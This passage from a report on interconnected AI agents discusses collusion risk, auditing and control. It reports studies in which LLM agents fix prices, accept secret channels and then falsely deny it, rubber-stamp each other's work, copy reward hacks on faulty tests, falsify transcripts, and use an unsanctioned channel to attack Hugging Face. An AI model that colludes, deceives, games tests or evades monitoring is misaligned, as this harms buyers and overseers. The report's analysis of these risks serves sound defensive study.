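Collusion holds if this is no more than 100, which means that 0.9^L must be at least (16 − 10)/(16 − 4) = 0.5.

| Days before rivals react | Value of undercutting | Value of colluding | Does collusion hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 100 | Yes |
| 3 | 73 | 100 | Yes |
| 6 | 96 | 100 | Yes |
| 7 | 103 | 100 | No |
| 14 | 133 | 100 | No |

Now suppose the suppliers adopt a protocol that lets any agent look up their current prices. Rivals then learn of a price cut within a day instead of after a week. Undercutting is now worth 52 instead of 103, so no supplier does it.

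Buyers' agents can also find the cheapest supplier faster, so a price cut should win more customers. If undercutting earned 25 a day instead of 16, collusion would break down even if rivals took only four days to react. But if they reacted after one day, undercutting would have to earn more than 64 a day to be worthwhile. Faster price sharing therefore helps buyers find low offers but can also discourage suppliers from making them.

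Prices have risen in some markets after being made public and fallen in others. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found in a 1997 study that prices rose by 15–20% within a year, probably because competition had weakened. In Israel, Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi found that supermarket prices fell by about 4–5% after a law made the chains publish them online. One likely reason is that concrete buyers had negotiated private discounts, which publication revealed to rivals, while anyone could already read the prices on a supermarket's shelves. Quotes that a supplier's agent sends to one restaurant are more like the concrete discounts.

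The model overstates how much speed matters in stable markets. A daily discount factor of 0.9 is far steeper than any interest rate would justify, and makes more sense as a 10% chance each day that the arrangement will end for some other reason, such as a new competitor. With a discount factor of 0.99, collusion would survive a delay of up to 68 days, so cutting the delay from a week to a day would not affect whether it survives.

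### Prices that rise without a message

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would behave like the suppliers in this model. Two GPT-4 agents each set one firm's price for 300 rounds. They could see both firms' past prices but could not exchange messages. Their instructions asked for long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions.

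Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions of the instructions. When the instructions stressed profit, the firms earned almost as much as a monopolist would have. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Fish and colleagues then went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This made the agent set substantially higher prices, so fear of retaliation was at least part of the cause. GPT-4 is now very old, but an August 2026 update of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2.

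*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on sharing prices. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents with long time horizons set prices about 22% above the competitive level, but only 7% above it when one agent had less access to its competitor's past prices. In the paper's theoretical model, a seller that can't reliably detect a price cut can't credibly threaten to punish one. A protocol that gave every seller the same price history would remove that obstacle to collusion. However, the experiment compared equal access with unequal access, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of hiding prices from all sellers.

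A shared protocol may also bring in more sellers, which should make collusion harder. In the same experiments, prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But four sellers don't always prevent collusion. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran four-seller markets with the cheapest models from four companies. Groups of Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Mixing the companies' models did not reliably reduce collusion, and some mixed markets were more collusive than the single-model market for any of the models in the mix. Regulators therefore can't assume that competition between AI companies will prevent collusion between their agents.

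Similar effects have appeared outside the laboratory with simpler software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations that found profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no way to message each other. Lee notes that in markets with two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted the software.

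### When agents can talk privately

Direct communication makes collusion easier. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to rival agents while running a simulated vending business. A forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, describes a simulated auction with an optional chat channel, in which models from every major developer agreed on minimum prices. These models were instructed to maximise profit, but not to collude.

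*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that were supposed to work for a whole team, for example by sharing out software tasks or scheduling meetings. It gave two members a private channel and measured whether the pair gained an advantage over the rest of the team. With ordinary instructions, the pair's advantage rose for 11 of 19 models, which is weak evidence because chance alone would produce an increase for nine or ten. When the pair were told to maximise their own joint reward, their advantage rose for 15 of the 19. A private channel therefore seems much more likely to help agents that already have a reason to collude than to give them that reason. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, so secrecy may not explain the whole effect.

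Nakamura and colleagues also tested two remedies. In the first, a monitoring model read the private messages and posted any side deals where the whole team could see them. This cut the advantage of pairs told to collude by almost 90%. The second remedy let agents see an unalterable record of a colleague's real availability when colluding agents falsely claimed that the colleague was unavailable for meetings. The other agents, running on GPT-4.1 Mini, accepted the false claim in 8 of 40 cases without the record and in none with it.

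The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but this was an easy test of the record because the researchers gave every agent correct information directly. A restaurant's agent would find it harder to check a claim that frost had ruined the tomato crop.

Agents also seem willing to accept private channels when offered them. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered 12 models either a private channel or secret hints in two games, one about bluffing at cards and one about sharing an orchard. When the offer said the tool was unfair to the other players, ten models still accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused that offer, but they accepted 49–100% of the time, depending on the tool and the model, when it didn't mention the unfairness. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6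 Sol and Claude Opus 5, always accepted a neutrally described private channel unless the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator.

A player may accept a private channel without bad intentions. It may reasonably assume that a tool on offer is part of the game, and a restaurant and its supplier need to talk privately too. Zeng and Rudzicz tested how agents used the tools on only four small models. Once these models had the channel, they colluded openly and challenged another player's claim on 31% of occasions, down from 98%.

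The results on honesty are more worrying. When researchers asked the newer models whether they had accepted a secret tool, the models falsely denied it in 72 of 456 cases, almost all of them cases where the person asking could not check the record. Claude Opus 5 never denied it, while Claude Sonnet 5 always did when only its own report was available.

Forbidding private channels would not end private communication. Agents may find a channel that nobody meant to provide, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. They could also hide signals in ordinary-looking messages or bids, so an auditor who reads every message may still miss an agreement.

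### Collusion that outlasts the reward

A company that discovers collusion will probably try to remove the incentive for it or replace one of the agents. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested both remedies on pairs of agents that checked each other's coding work. The rules allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after reading its complete log. But the logs were at least 2,000 characters long and each message could hold only 200, so an agent that obeyed the rules had to reject everything, even though it earned points for accepting correct work.

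*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar game in which the work was correct about 87% of the time. Each verdict earned 10 points if it matched the quality of the work, so accepting work without evidence earned 8.7 points on average, while obeying the rule and rejecting it earned 1.3. Most agents learned to approve each other's work without reading it.

Cahyono took 45 pairs that had begun doing this, 15 for each of three models, saved their histories, and restarted each history with one thing changed. The whole study included 1,325 runs.

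| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that the points had stopped: rounds in which both still accepted | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| One agent replaced, no points: verdicts in which the remaining agent still accepted | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| One agent replaced, points continue: runs in which mutual acceptance returned within five rounds | 15 of 30 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
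| Both agents' memory wiped, no points: rounds in which both accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Complete logs allowed through: faulty work accepted | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 2 of 45 |

The last row matters most for protocol designers. The agents broke the rule because the channel was too small for the evidence the rule required, and they checked properly once it could carry that evidence. If a protocol requires a supplier's agent to prove where its tomatoes came from but has no room for the proof, agents may learn to approve each other's orders without it.

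It is unclear how far this applies to price fixing. Cahyono tried two market games, but neither gave a usable test. The rule was also unusual because nobody could follow it, and some would call approving correct work under it common sense rather than collusion. Still, the agents kept the habit after the reason for it was gone, which suggests that removing an incentive may not be enough to stop the behavior.

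Training can also reduce collusion. When Luo and colleagues rewarded a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for basing its verdicts on evidence, mutual acceptance without evidence fell from 65% of rounds to 1%. The trained agent kept refusing even when its untrained partner accepted. But a protocol can't make every company train its agents this way.

### Copying a cheat

Bad behaviour can spread between agents that have no agreement with each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to produce that test's expected answer. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, though about four-fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna.

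When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat copied it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Luna, and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Exposure to cheating wasn't fully random, since some neighbours had chosen to cheat rather than being planted, but agents also cheated more when they saw cheating in the experiments where Vaid controlled what they saw.

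This is imitation rather than collusion. A cheating agent gains nothing when another copies it, and the copier doesn't need the first agent to keep cheating. But a colluding supplier keeps its price high only while it expects the others to do the same. By this test, the agents in Cahyono's study that kept accepting work after their partners were replaced were following a habit.

Slowing down the exchange of prices may break a cartel, but it won't stop an agent from copying a trick it has already seen. Warnings worked better. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared in the networks, 30% of agents were cheating, but only 12% were when honest agents posted warnings. Timing also mattered. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated if the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where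 it saw an accepted cheat. No agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

### What the law lets rivals share

Competition law in the US and the EU forbids rivals to agree on prices, but two suppliers that watch each other's public prices and separately decide not to undercut usually break no law. *Position* (2026) argues that the law tolerates this because such collusion is difficult and unstable among people, which may not be true of AI agents. It recommends certifying agents before they make market decisions.

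Competitors can break the law by exchanging information even if they don't agree on prices. American courts usually weigh the likely effects and worry most when a few firms dominate the market and share current, detailed figures that buyers can't see. EU law is stricter about future prices. Rivals can break it by privately telling each other what they intend to charge, even if nobody shows that customers paid more.

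Sharing information through an intermediary can still be unlawful. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 over software that used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, the software may not use rivals' private data when it recommends a rent, and RealPage may train it on private data only if the data is at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data access supports the theory behind the case.

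The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in 2016. The operator of Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system, had sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The court held that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it, but that sending the message didn't by itself prove that they knew. If a supplier's agent receives such a message and no employee reads it, a court will have to decide what the supplier knew. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, as saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so companies that blame their agents are unlikely to get much sympathy.

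Writing a standard together is normally lawful because customers benefit when products work with each other. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission sees little risk if all competitors can take part, the procedure is transparent, adoption is voluntary and access is on fair terms. A2A's specification is public and nobody has to use it, but only eight companies vote on its contents, so it may not meet the condition that all competitors can take part. Regulators would then examine the standard's actual effects rather than treat the committee as automatically illegal.

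Using a standards body to exclude a competitor is riskier. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to protect a maker of steel conduit (piping for electrical wires) from antitrust liability for packing a meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit.

Even the fields in a shared format can make collusion easier. In 1992, the US Justice Department sued eight airlines and the company that distributed their fares. It alleged that the airlines had used the fare system to announce future fares, then changed or withdrew them depending on how their rivals responded. The airlines settled and accepted limits on such announcements. Two suppliers may agree to include a price field in every quote, but they are not allowed to agree on the price they enter, and a field for next month's price would warrant legal review.

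### Which features matter most

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) identifies continuous price signals, shared memory and lasting chat channels as features that help agents collude. It recommends one-off interactions in which agents can't see each other's current choices, and messages limited to what the task needs. Changing most of these features to prevent collusion would also make honest business harder.

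| Feature | Likely effect on collusion | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Prices that every seller can look up | Raises the risk, because rivals notice cuts sooner | Buyers find it easier to compare offers |
| Lasting private channels between sellers | Raise the risk, because sellers can agree directly | Sellers need them for lawful projects, such as sharing a lorry |
| One intermediary for many sellers | Raises the risk, because it sees all their prices | It may also be the best place to stop faults from spreading |
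| Claims that others can check | Lower the risk that colluders will deceive outsiders | Signed prices could let cartel members prove that they kept to a deal |
| Records of what agents did | Lower the risk if auditors can read them | They raise it if competing sellers can read them |
| Sealed quotes with fixed fields | Lower the risk, because sellers can't see or discuss each other's offers | They suit simple orders but not negotiations |

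Price sharing and common intermediaries probably deserve the most attention. Both have led to antitrust cases, and the experiments by Keppo and colleagues support the concern about price sharing. The evidence that a private channel makes otherwise honest agents collude is much weaker.

A2A's core rules seem to add little risk of collusion. A quote goes to one client, the Agent Card doesn't have to list prices, and each supplier decides who may log in. The main weakness is that a supplier could pose as a restaurant and ask its rivals for quotes every hour. Reliable identification would make this harder. A gateway between restaurants and suppliers needs more care, because every quote would pass through it. Its operator could show each restaurant its own offers and hide each supplier's offers from the others.

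Buyers can also make price cuts harder to punish. If a restaurant seals the bids and fixes the winner's price for a month, rivals can't win the business back for 30 days. In the pricing model with a daily discount factor of 0.9, undercutting is then worth about 155, compared with 100 from colluding. With a discount factor of 0.99, colluding would still be worth more.

None of these measures would stop agents that learn to keep prices high by watching competitors' public prices, as the German petrol stations' software seems to have done. A competition authority would have to compare prices with costs to detect this, because the agents would not exchange any messages.

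## Can people still see and stop what connected agents do?

When agents do exchange messages, their owners may still struggle to work out what happened. If one agent passes work to a second and the second passes it to a third, each owner holds only part of the evidence. Perhaps none of them knows enough to explain a mistake or stop it in time.

### A wrong order through three companies

Suppose a restaurant's agent asks a broker's agent for 40 kilos of tomatoes. The broker's agent sends a supplier's agent an order for 40 crates. Each crate holds ten kilos, so 400 kilos arrive. The restaurant refuses to pay for the extra 360 kilos, and all three companies check their records.

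Under A2A, this is two separate tasks. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the agent that receives the work always creates the task's identifier, so the broker's server issued the first and the supplier's the second. The core protocol doesn't require a link between the two tasks. Under A2A's guidance for companies, messages also leave out the client's identity, because the login establishes it. The supplier therefore knows that the broker placed the order, but may not know whose agent made the original request or what it asked for.

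| Company | What its A2A records can show | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Its request for 40 kilos, the states of the first task and the broker's confirmation | Which supplier the broker used, and what the broker ordered |
| Broker | Both tasks, if it kept them | Why its agent changed kilos to crates |
| Supplier | The order for 40 crates, and the login that sent it | The restaurant's request for 40 kilos |

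An investigator with all three sets of records could quickly find where the quantity changed. The restaurant can't do this alone. Even if it has an account with the supplier and learns the second task's identifier, the supplier's server should reply that it can't find the task. Servers give the same reply whether a task doesn't exist or belongs to somebody else, which stops outsiders from discovering other firms' business by guessing identifiers. Servers can also delete finished tasks. The specification recommends audit trails for sensitive operations but doesn't require them, and it advises companies to log as little personal information as possible.

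The reason for the error is harder to find than its location. The broker's agent may have misread the message, used an old product list with tomatoes listed by the crate, or followed a hidden instruction in the supplier's catalogue. A different company would be to blame in each case. The agent-building toolkit trpc-agent-go can send records of tool calls and reasoning through A2A's extension fields, but the broker would have had to switch this on before the order. If the broker kept no such record, nobody can reliably work out why its agent wrote "crates".

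Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, argue that opaque execution makes debugging, verification and assigning liability harder, and that companies will need fuller audit trails than A2A guarantees. Longer chains of companies are harder to trace. If each company independently has a 90% chance of keeping and releasing usable records, investigators can trace a chain of three companies 73% of the time and a chain of six 53% of the time.

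### Joining the records

A shared trace identifier would make the three companies' records much easier to match. The restaurant's agent would attach a random number to its request, and the broker's agent would copy the number onto its order to the supplier. A2A's guidance recommends doing this with standard web headers. Each company could then search its logs for that number, but would still have to decide whether to share the results.

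A2A's Traceability extension can return the evidence to the client. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes a structured log in which an agent lists every tool and agent it called. If the supplier's agent also supports the extension, its log can be included in the broker's. The restaurant could then trace its request for 40 kilos to the order for 40 crates. However, the broker's agent writes its own part of the log and could leave something out. The log also lists what agents requested but not why they requested it.

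The broker may not want to share this much, because the log could reveal its supplier and the restaurant might buy directly next time. Aion publishes a different extension, also called Traceability, that sends only the identifier forward. Servers use it to match records in shared logging systems and should not return trace data to the client. This protects the broker's privacy better, but the restaurant learns nothing unless someone gives it access to those logs. An agent that supports one of these extensions doesn't automatically support the other, so companies could use the same messaging protocol and still keep records in incompatible ways.

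Neither extension stops the broker from editing its log after the complaint. A signed log can make such edits detectable because each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing "crates" to "kilos" in an old entry breaks every later link. The broker could rebuild the entire log, so somebody else needs to hold a recent hash for comparison. The supplier should also keep the broker's signature on the order itself, which would make it hard for the broker to deny having asked for crates. But a signature can't show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it or that the log is complete.

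A company can also record traffic at a gateway that its agents can't alter. A proposal for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, would observe agents' traffic this way. It would pass on an identifier for the user who delegated authority along with the trace identifier, so that an investigator could connect an order to a person. Recording only one protocol isn't enough. Ghumare points out that a request may reach an agent through A2A and continue to its tools through an MCP gateway, and that companies instrument each layer separately. If the mistake about the crates came from a product list, the evidence would be in the MCP records.

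### Permission with limits

Good records help after a mistake, but a limited credential could have prevented this one. Suppose the restaurant gave the broker a credential that let it order at most 50 kilos, for this task only, until six on Friday morning. If the supplier's server could read and enforce those limits, it would have rejected the order for 40 crates.

A2A doesn't define a credential like this. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes a working draft of the protocol that leaves it to the agent's maker, the credential's issuer or an extension to define a permission's scope, validity and revocation. AGNTCY has its own identity service, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap, but the draft's wording is explicit. The project proposes, but doesn't yet issue, a credential that names the person who gave approval, the agents acting for that person,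 the task, the permitted action and an expiry time.

AGNTCY's current service controls which tools an agent may use in general, and checks those rules each time the agent calls a tool. The timing of the check determines how soon withdrawing permission takes effect. If a supplier accepts hour-long credentials until they expire, a broker that receives one at 10:00 and loses permission at 10:05 could keep ordering until 11:00. Checking permission for every order would stop the next one, but the supplier would then have to decide what to do when the checking service was offline.

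Orders are also hard to check automatically, because an A2A message has no standard field for what the sender wants to do. An MCP request names the tool, so a gateway can easily block a tool called "place_order". For A2A, AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the action and the items involved. The declaration could only narrow the sender's existing permissions, because otherwise a broker's agent could raise its own limit by declaring a higher one. The supplier would still have to compare the declaration with the order.

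Permissions across companies also depend on knowing which agent is making a request. Usually, a company must register each agent with each partner. A broker with 20 agents and 50 suppliers could need 1,000 registrations, which makes it tempting to let all 20 agents share one account. A supplier's records would then identify the broker but not which agent made a mistake. A draft IETF standard would let an agent use a web address as its identifier, where partners would find its public keys. MCP's July 2026 version already recommends this method for clients without an existing registration. The method should make it much easier to give each agent its own identity.

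The US government's work on this subject is starting with agents used inside companies. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a NIST project to link agents' actions to the people who authorised them. They ask how agents could keep tamper-proof records of their actions and intentions, how to update an agent's permissions when it gains access to new tools, and how to limit its permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

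Their candidate standards include MCP and OAuth but not A2A, and the first phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. Starting there is reasonable because a company can control and monitor its own agents. But a method that works for the restaurant's own agents won't let the owner inspect the broker's records.

### Stopping an order

Suppose the restaurant's owner notices an unusually high price on the broker's confirmation at 10:10 on Wednesday. The supplier's agent confirmed the order at 10:04, and the broker's agent finished its own task a minute later. A2A doesn't allow anyone to cancel a completed task, and a task is completed once the agents finish their work, even though the lorry carrying the tomatoes won't leave until Thursday night. The restaurant's agent has to open a new task and ask the broker to reverse the order.

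If both tasks were still running, the restaurant could send a cancel request only for its task with the broker. The broker's agent would need to send its own cancel request to the supplier. The broker's server could then report the restaurant's task as cancelled while the supplier was still loading crates.

A stop message designed for chains of agents would have to reach every agent working on the order, and the sender would need to find out which ones had stopped. The message would also need reliable authentication, since a rival that could forge a stop message could shut down the restaurant's deliveries. The companies would have to agree in advance what to do with half-finished work. It may be cheaper, for example, to let a lorry finish its round than to turn it back with ten other customers' orders on board.

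Withdrawing the broker's credential is less precise, but it could work even if the broker's agent ignored messages, as long as the supplier checked the credential before acting. It would block further orders but wouldn't recover a payment or return a delivery. Reversing either would depend on the companies' contracts, much as it does when a person orders the wrong quantity.

Asking a person before placing the order would usually be better. A2A allows this through its "authorisation required" pause, but the remote agent decides when to pause. A broker's agent that takes 40 crates to be the right order has no reason to pause. The restaurant could set its own rule, such as requiring approval for any total above $200, but its agent can apply that rule only if the broker shows it the total before buying. AGNTCY argues that the approver should see both the original goal and the exact action. In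 this case, the owner would see the request for 40 kilos alongside the proposed order for 40 crates.

Large companies can't approve everything this way. If a company's agents make 10,000 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, each day's reviews take about 83 hours. If software selects the riskiest 1%, a person can review them in 50 minutes, but this only helps if the software can recognise the risky ones. Approval also shouldn't become permanent by accident. The working draft of A2A that AGNTCY quotes forbids agents from assuming that permission for one step covers later messages in the same task.

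### Scoring five protocols

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Richard Kang and Yudho Diponegoro compare MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) and ERC-8004 as of June 2026. They score each protocol out of 12 on its support for six functions that a group of agents might need to make decisions together. A protocol gets two points for each function it defines fully, one for each it defines partly and none otherwise.

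| Function | What a protocol must define | Protocols with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | How participants join, leave and receive roles | A2A, ACP, ERC-8004 |
| Deliberation | How participants exchange and challenge arguments | ACP |
| Voting | How to combine preferences, with a quorum and rounds | None |
| Dissent | How to keep minority views in the final decision | None |
| Human escalation | When and how to send a decision to a person | None |
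| Audit | A tamper-evident record that lets someone replay the decision | MCP, ERC-8004 |

No protocol gets full credit for any function. ACP and ERC-8004 score two, MCP and A2A score one, and ANP scores zero.

The claim that all five protocols lack human escalation is too strong. A2A's "authorisation required" pause lets an agent ask for human approval, although the specification doesn't define when it must ask. Kang and Diponegoro's own rule gives one point to a protocol that meets part of a definition, so A2A should get one. MCP lets a server ask the user for input during a task, but they don't count this because it isn't designed for escalating decisions. Whether MCP should get a point is less clear, since asking for a missing delivery date isn't the same as asking a manager to overrule an agent.

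Developers may use A2A's pause more narrowly than the specification allows. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a technical reference page, describes the paused state only as needing authentication. A developer who relied on that description could build a login screen with no way for anyone to approve or refuse the action.

The audit scores also look inconsistent. MCP gets a point partly because tool calls return structured responses, while A2A gets none even though it has task identifiers, timestamps and stored histories. Giving A2A one point for audit and one for escalation would raise its score to three, which is still low but would be the highest of the five unless similar corrections raised the others.

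The paper also contains factual errors. It describes Agent Cards as JSON-LD, a format for linking data, but the specification uses ordinary JSON. It says Google transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2026, but the transfer happened in June 2025. It says version 1.0.1 introduced extensions in May 2026, but Stephens and colleagues described extensions already in use in September 2025. One of those extensions checked a task's purpose and budget before an agent accepted it, which weakens the paper's claim that nobody had proposed an extension for governance. These errors don't change the finding that the protocols lack voting and a way to preserve dissent.

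But a messaging protocol may not need either. In the paper's main example, five agents vote on whether a system's design meets a company's compliance rules, and the decision goes to a vice-president if their average confidence falls below 0.6. The company could run that vote in its own software and use A2A only to send the votes, just as a board can vote by email even though the email standard has no voting function. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that governance can work without support in the protocol.

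Escalation and audit belong in a shared standard more than voting does because they depend on other companies. A restaurant can set up a vote among its own agents, but it needs a broker's agreement to make the broker's agent pause, explain an order or preserve its history. A common method would save the restaurant from negotiating the details with every broker.

### Who should be able to read the messages

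In 1999, members of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) debated whether to build a form of monitoring, legally required wiretaps, into its communication standards. The IETF declined to do so in RFC 2804, a policy document published in May 2000. It argued that wiretapping requirements would make protocols more complex and therefore less secure, and that the law differed between countries. It took no position on whether wiretapping was right. It recommended that anyone who built a wiretapping system publish the design so that others could look for flaws.

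In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders listened to about 100 people, including the Greek prime minister, through the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone network. Equipment makers had designed those functions for lawful surveillance.

A later dispute concerned companies that wanted to read their own traffic. Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts most web connections. In older versions, a server could set up its connections with one long-lived key. A bank could copy this key to monitoring equipment in its data centre and decrypt recorded traffic to investigate fraud, faults or an attack. But anyone who stole the key could also decrypt years of recorded traffic. TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, removed that method. Each connection now normally uses fresh temporary keys, so stealing the server's long-lived key doesn't expose old traffic.

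Representatives of American banks had asked the IETF in 2016 to keep the older method. They argued that banks owned the systems at both ends and had a duty to monitor them, and that replacing the monitoring equipment would be expensive. Other engineers then proposed ways to give a monitor access to TLS 1.3 traffic, including one that both the client and the server would have to accept. Opponents replied that nobody could confine such a feature to data centres, and that governments might demand its use on the public internet. They thought companies should record what they needed on their own servers. The IETF adopted neither of the main proposals. In late 2018, the European standards body ETSI published a variant of TLS 1.3 with a reusable key for companies that still wanted to monitor traffic.

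Companies that use agents have similar reasons to want to see what those agents do. A broker's faulty agent could place wrong orders with hundreds of suppliers, and investigators would need to read the orders to find the fault. But a log of those orders would be valuable to a thief, because it could contain prices, customers' addresses and even passwords that someone had pasted into a message. Competing suppliers could also use the log to police a price-fixing agreement.

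Experience with encryption favours keeping records at each end instead of giving a hidden third party access to the connection. RFC 2804 defined wiretapping as interception that neither the sender nor the recipient knows about, so an audit log that both companies accept wouldn't qualify. A2A already suits this approach because it requires encryption in production, but the agents at each end can still read and save their messages. A gateway that reads traffic has to decrypt it first, so the companies should know who operates the gateway, what it stores and for how long.

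The banks generally trusted their own servers to keep accurate records, but an agent might have caused the problem under investigation, and it may be able to change any log it can write to. A company should therefore keep at least one copy of the log where its agents can't reach it. It could store the messages encrypted and give an outside auditor only their hashes and times. If an order went wrong, two designated people could together unlock the relevant messages, and the auditor could use the hashes to check that nobody had changed them.

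### Messages outside the protocol

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some of them communicated anyway and went on to attack Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a research organisation.

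The investigators had far more evidence than a restaurant would get from A2A. OpenAI gave them more than 1,000 full transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, as well as most of the messages. But the data still left out a small fraction of the communication and activity related to the attack, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Reading 70,000 messages at one minute each would take one person about 29 working weeks. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis and warned that these were often unreliable.

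AGNTCY cites the attack as a reason to limit an agent's authority to its current task. Such a limit could reduce the damage, but only where a system checks the agent's authority. These agents were never supposed to communicate, so stricter rules for official messages would not have controlled the messages they sent.

A protocol or gateway can record only the traffic sent through it. If the broker's and supplier's agents exchanged messages through another channel, the A2A logs could be complete and correctly signed but still leave out the conversation that explained the order. Companies therefore also need to restrict which systems their agents can reach and monitor the network for connections they didn't approve.

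They can also compare the records with what actually happened. If a supplier's gateway logged 20 orders on Thursday but the warehouse shipped 25, someone should find out where the other five came from, though they may be ordinary telephone orders. This check would miss agents that used an unofficial channel to agree on what to put in the 20 official orders. OpenAI controlled the whole test environment and could collect evidence from all its agents. When agents belong to different companies, an investigator may need permission or a court order from each company before learning that another channel existed.
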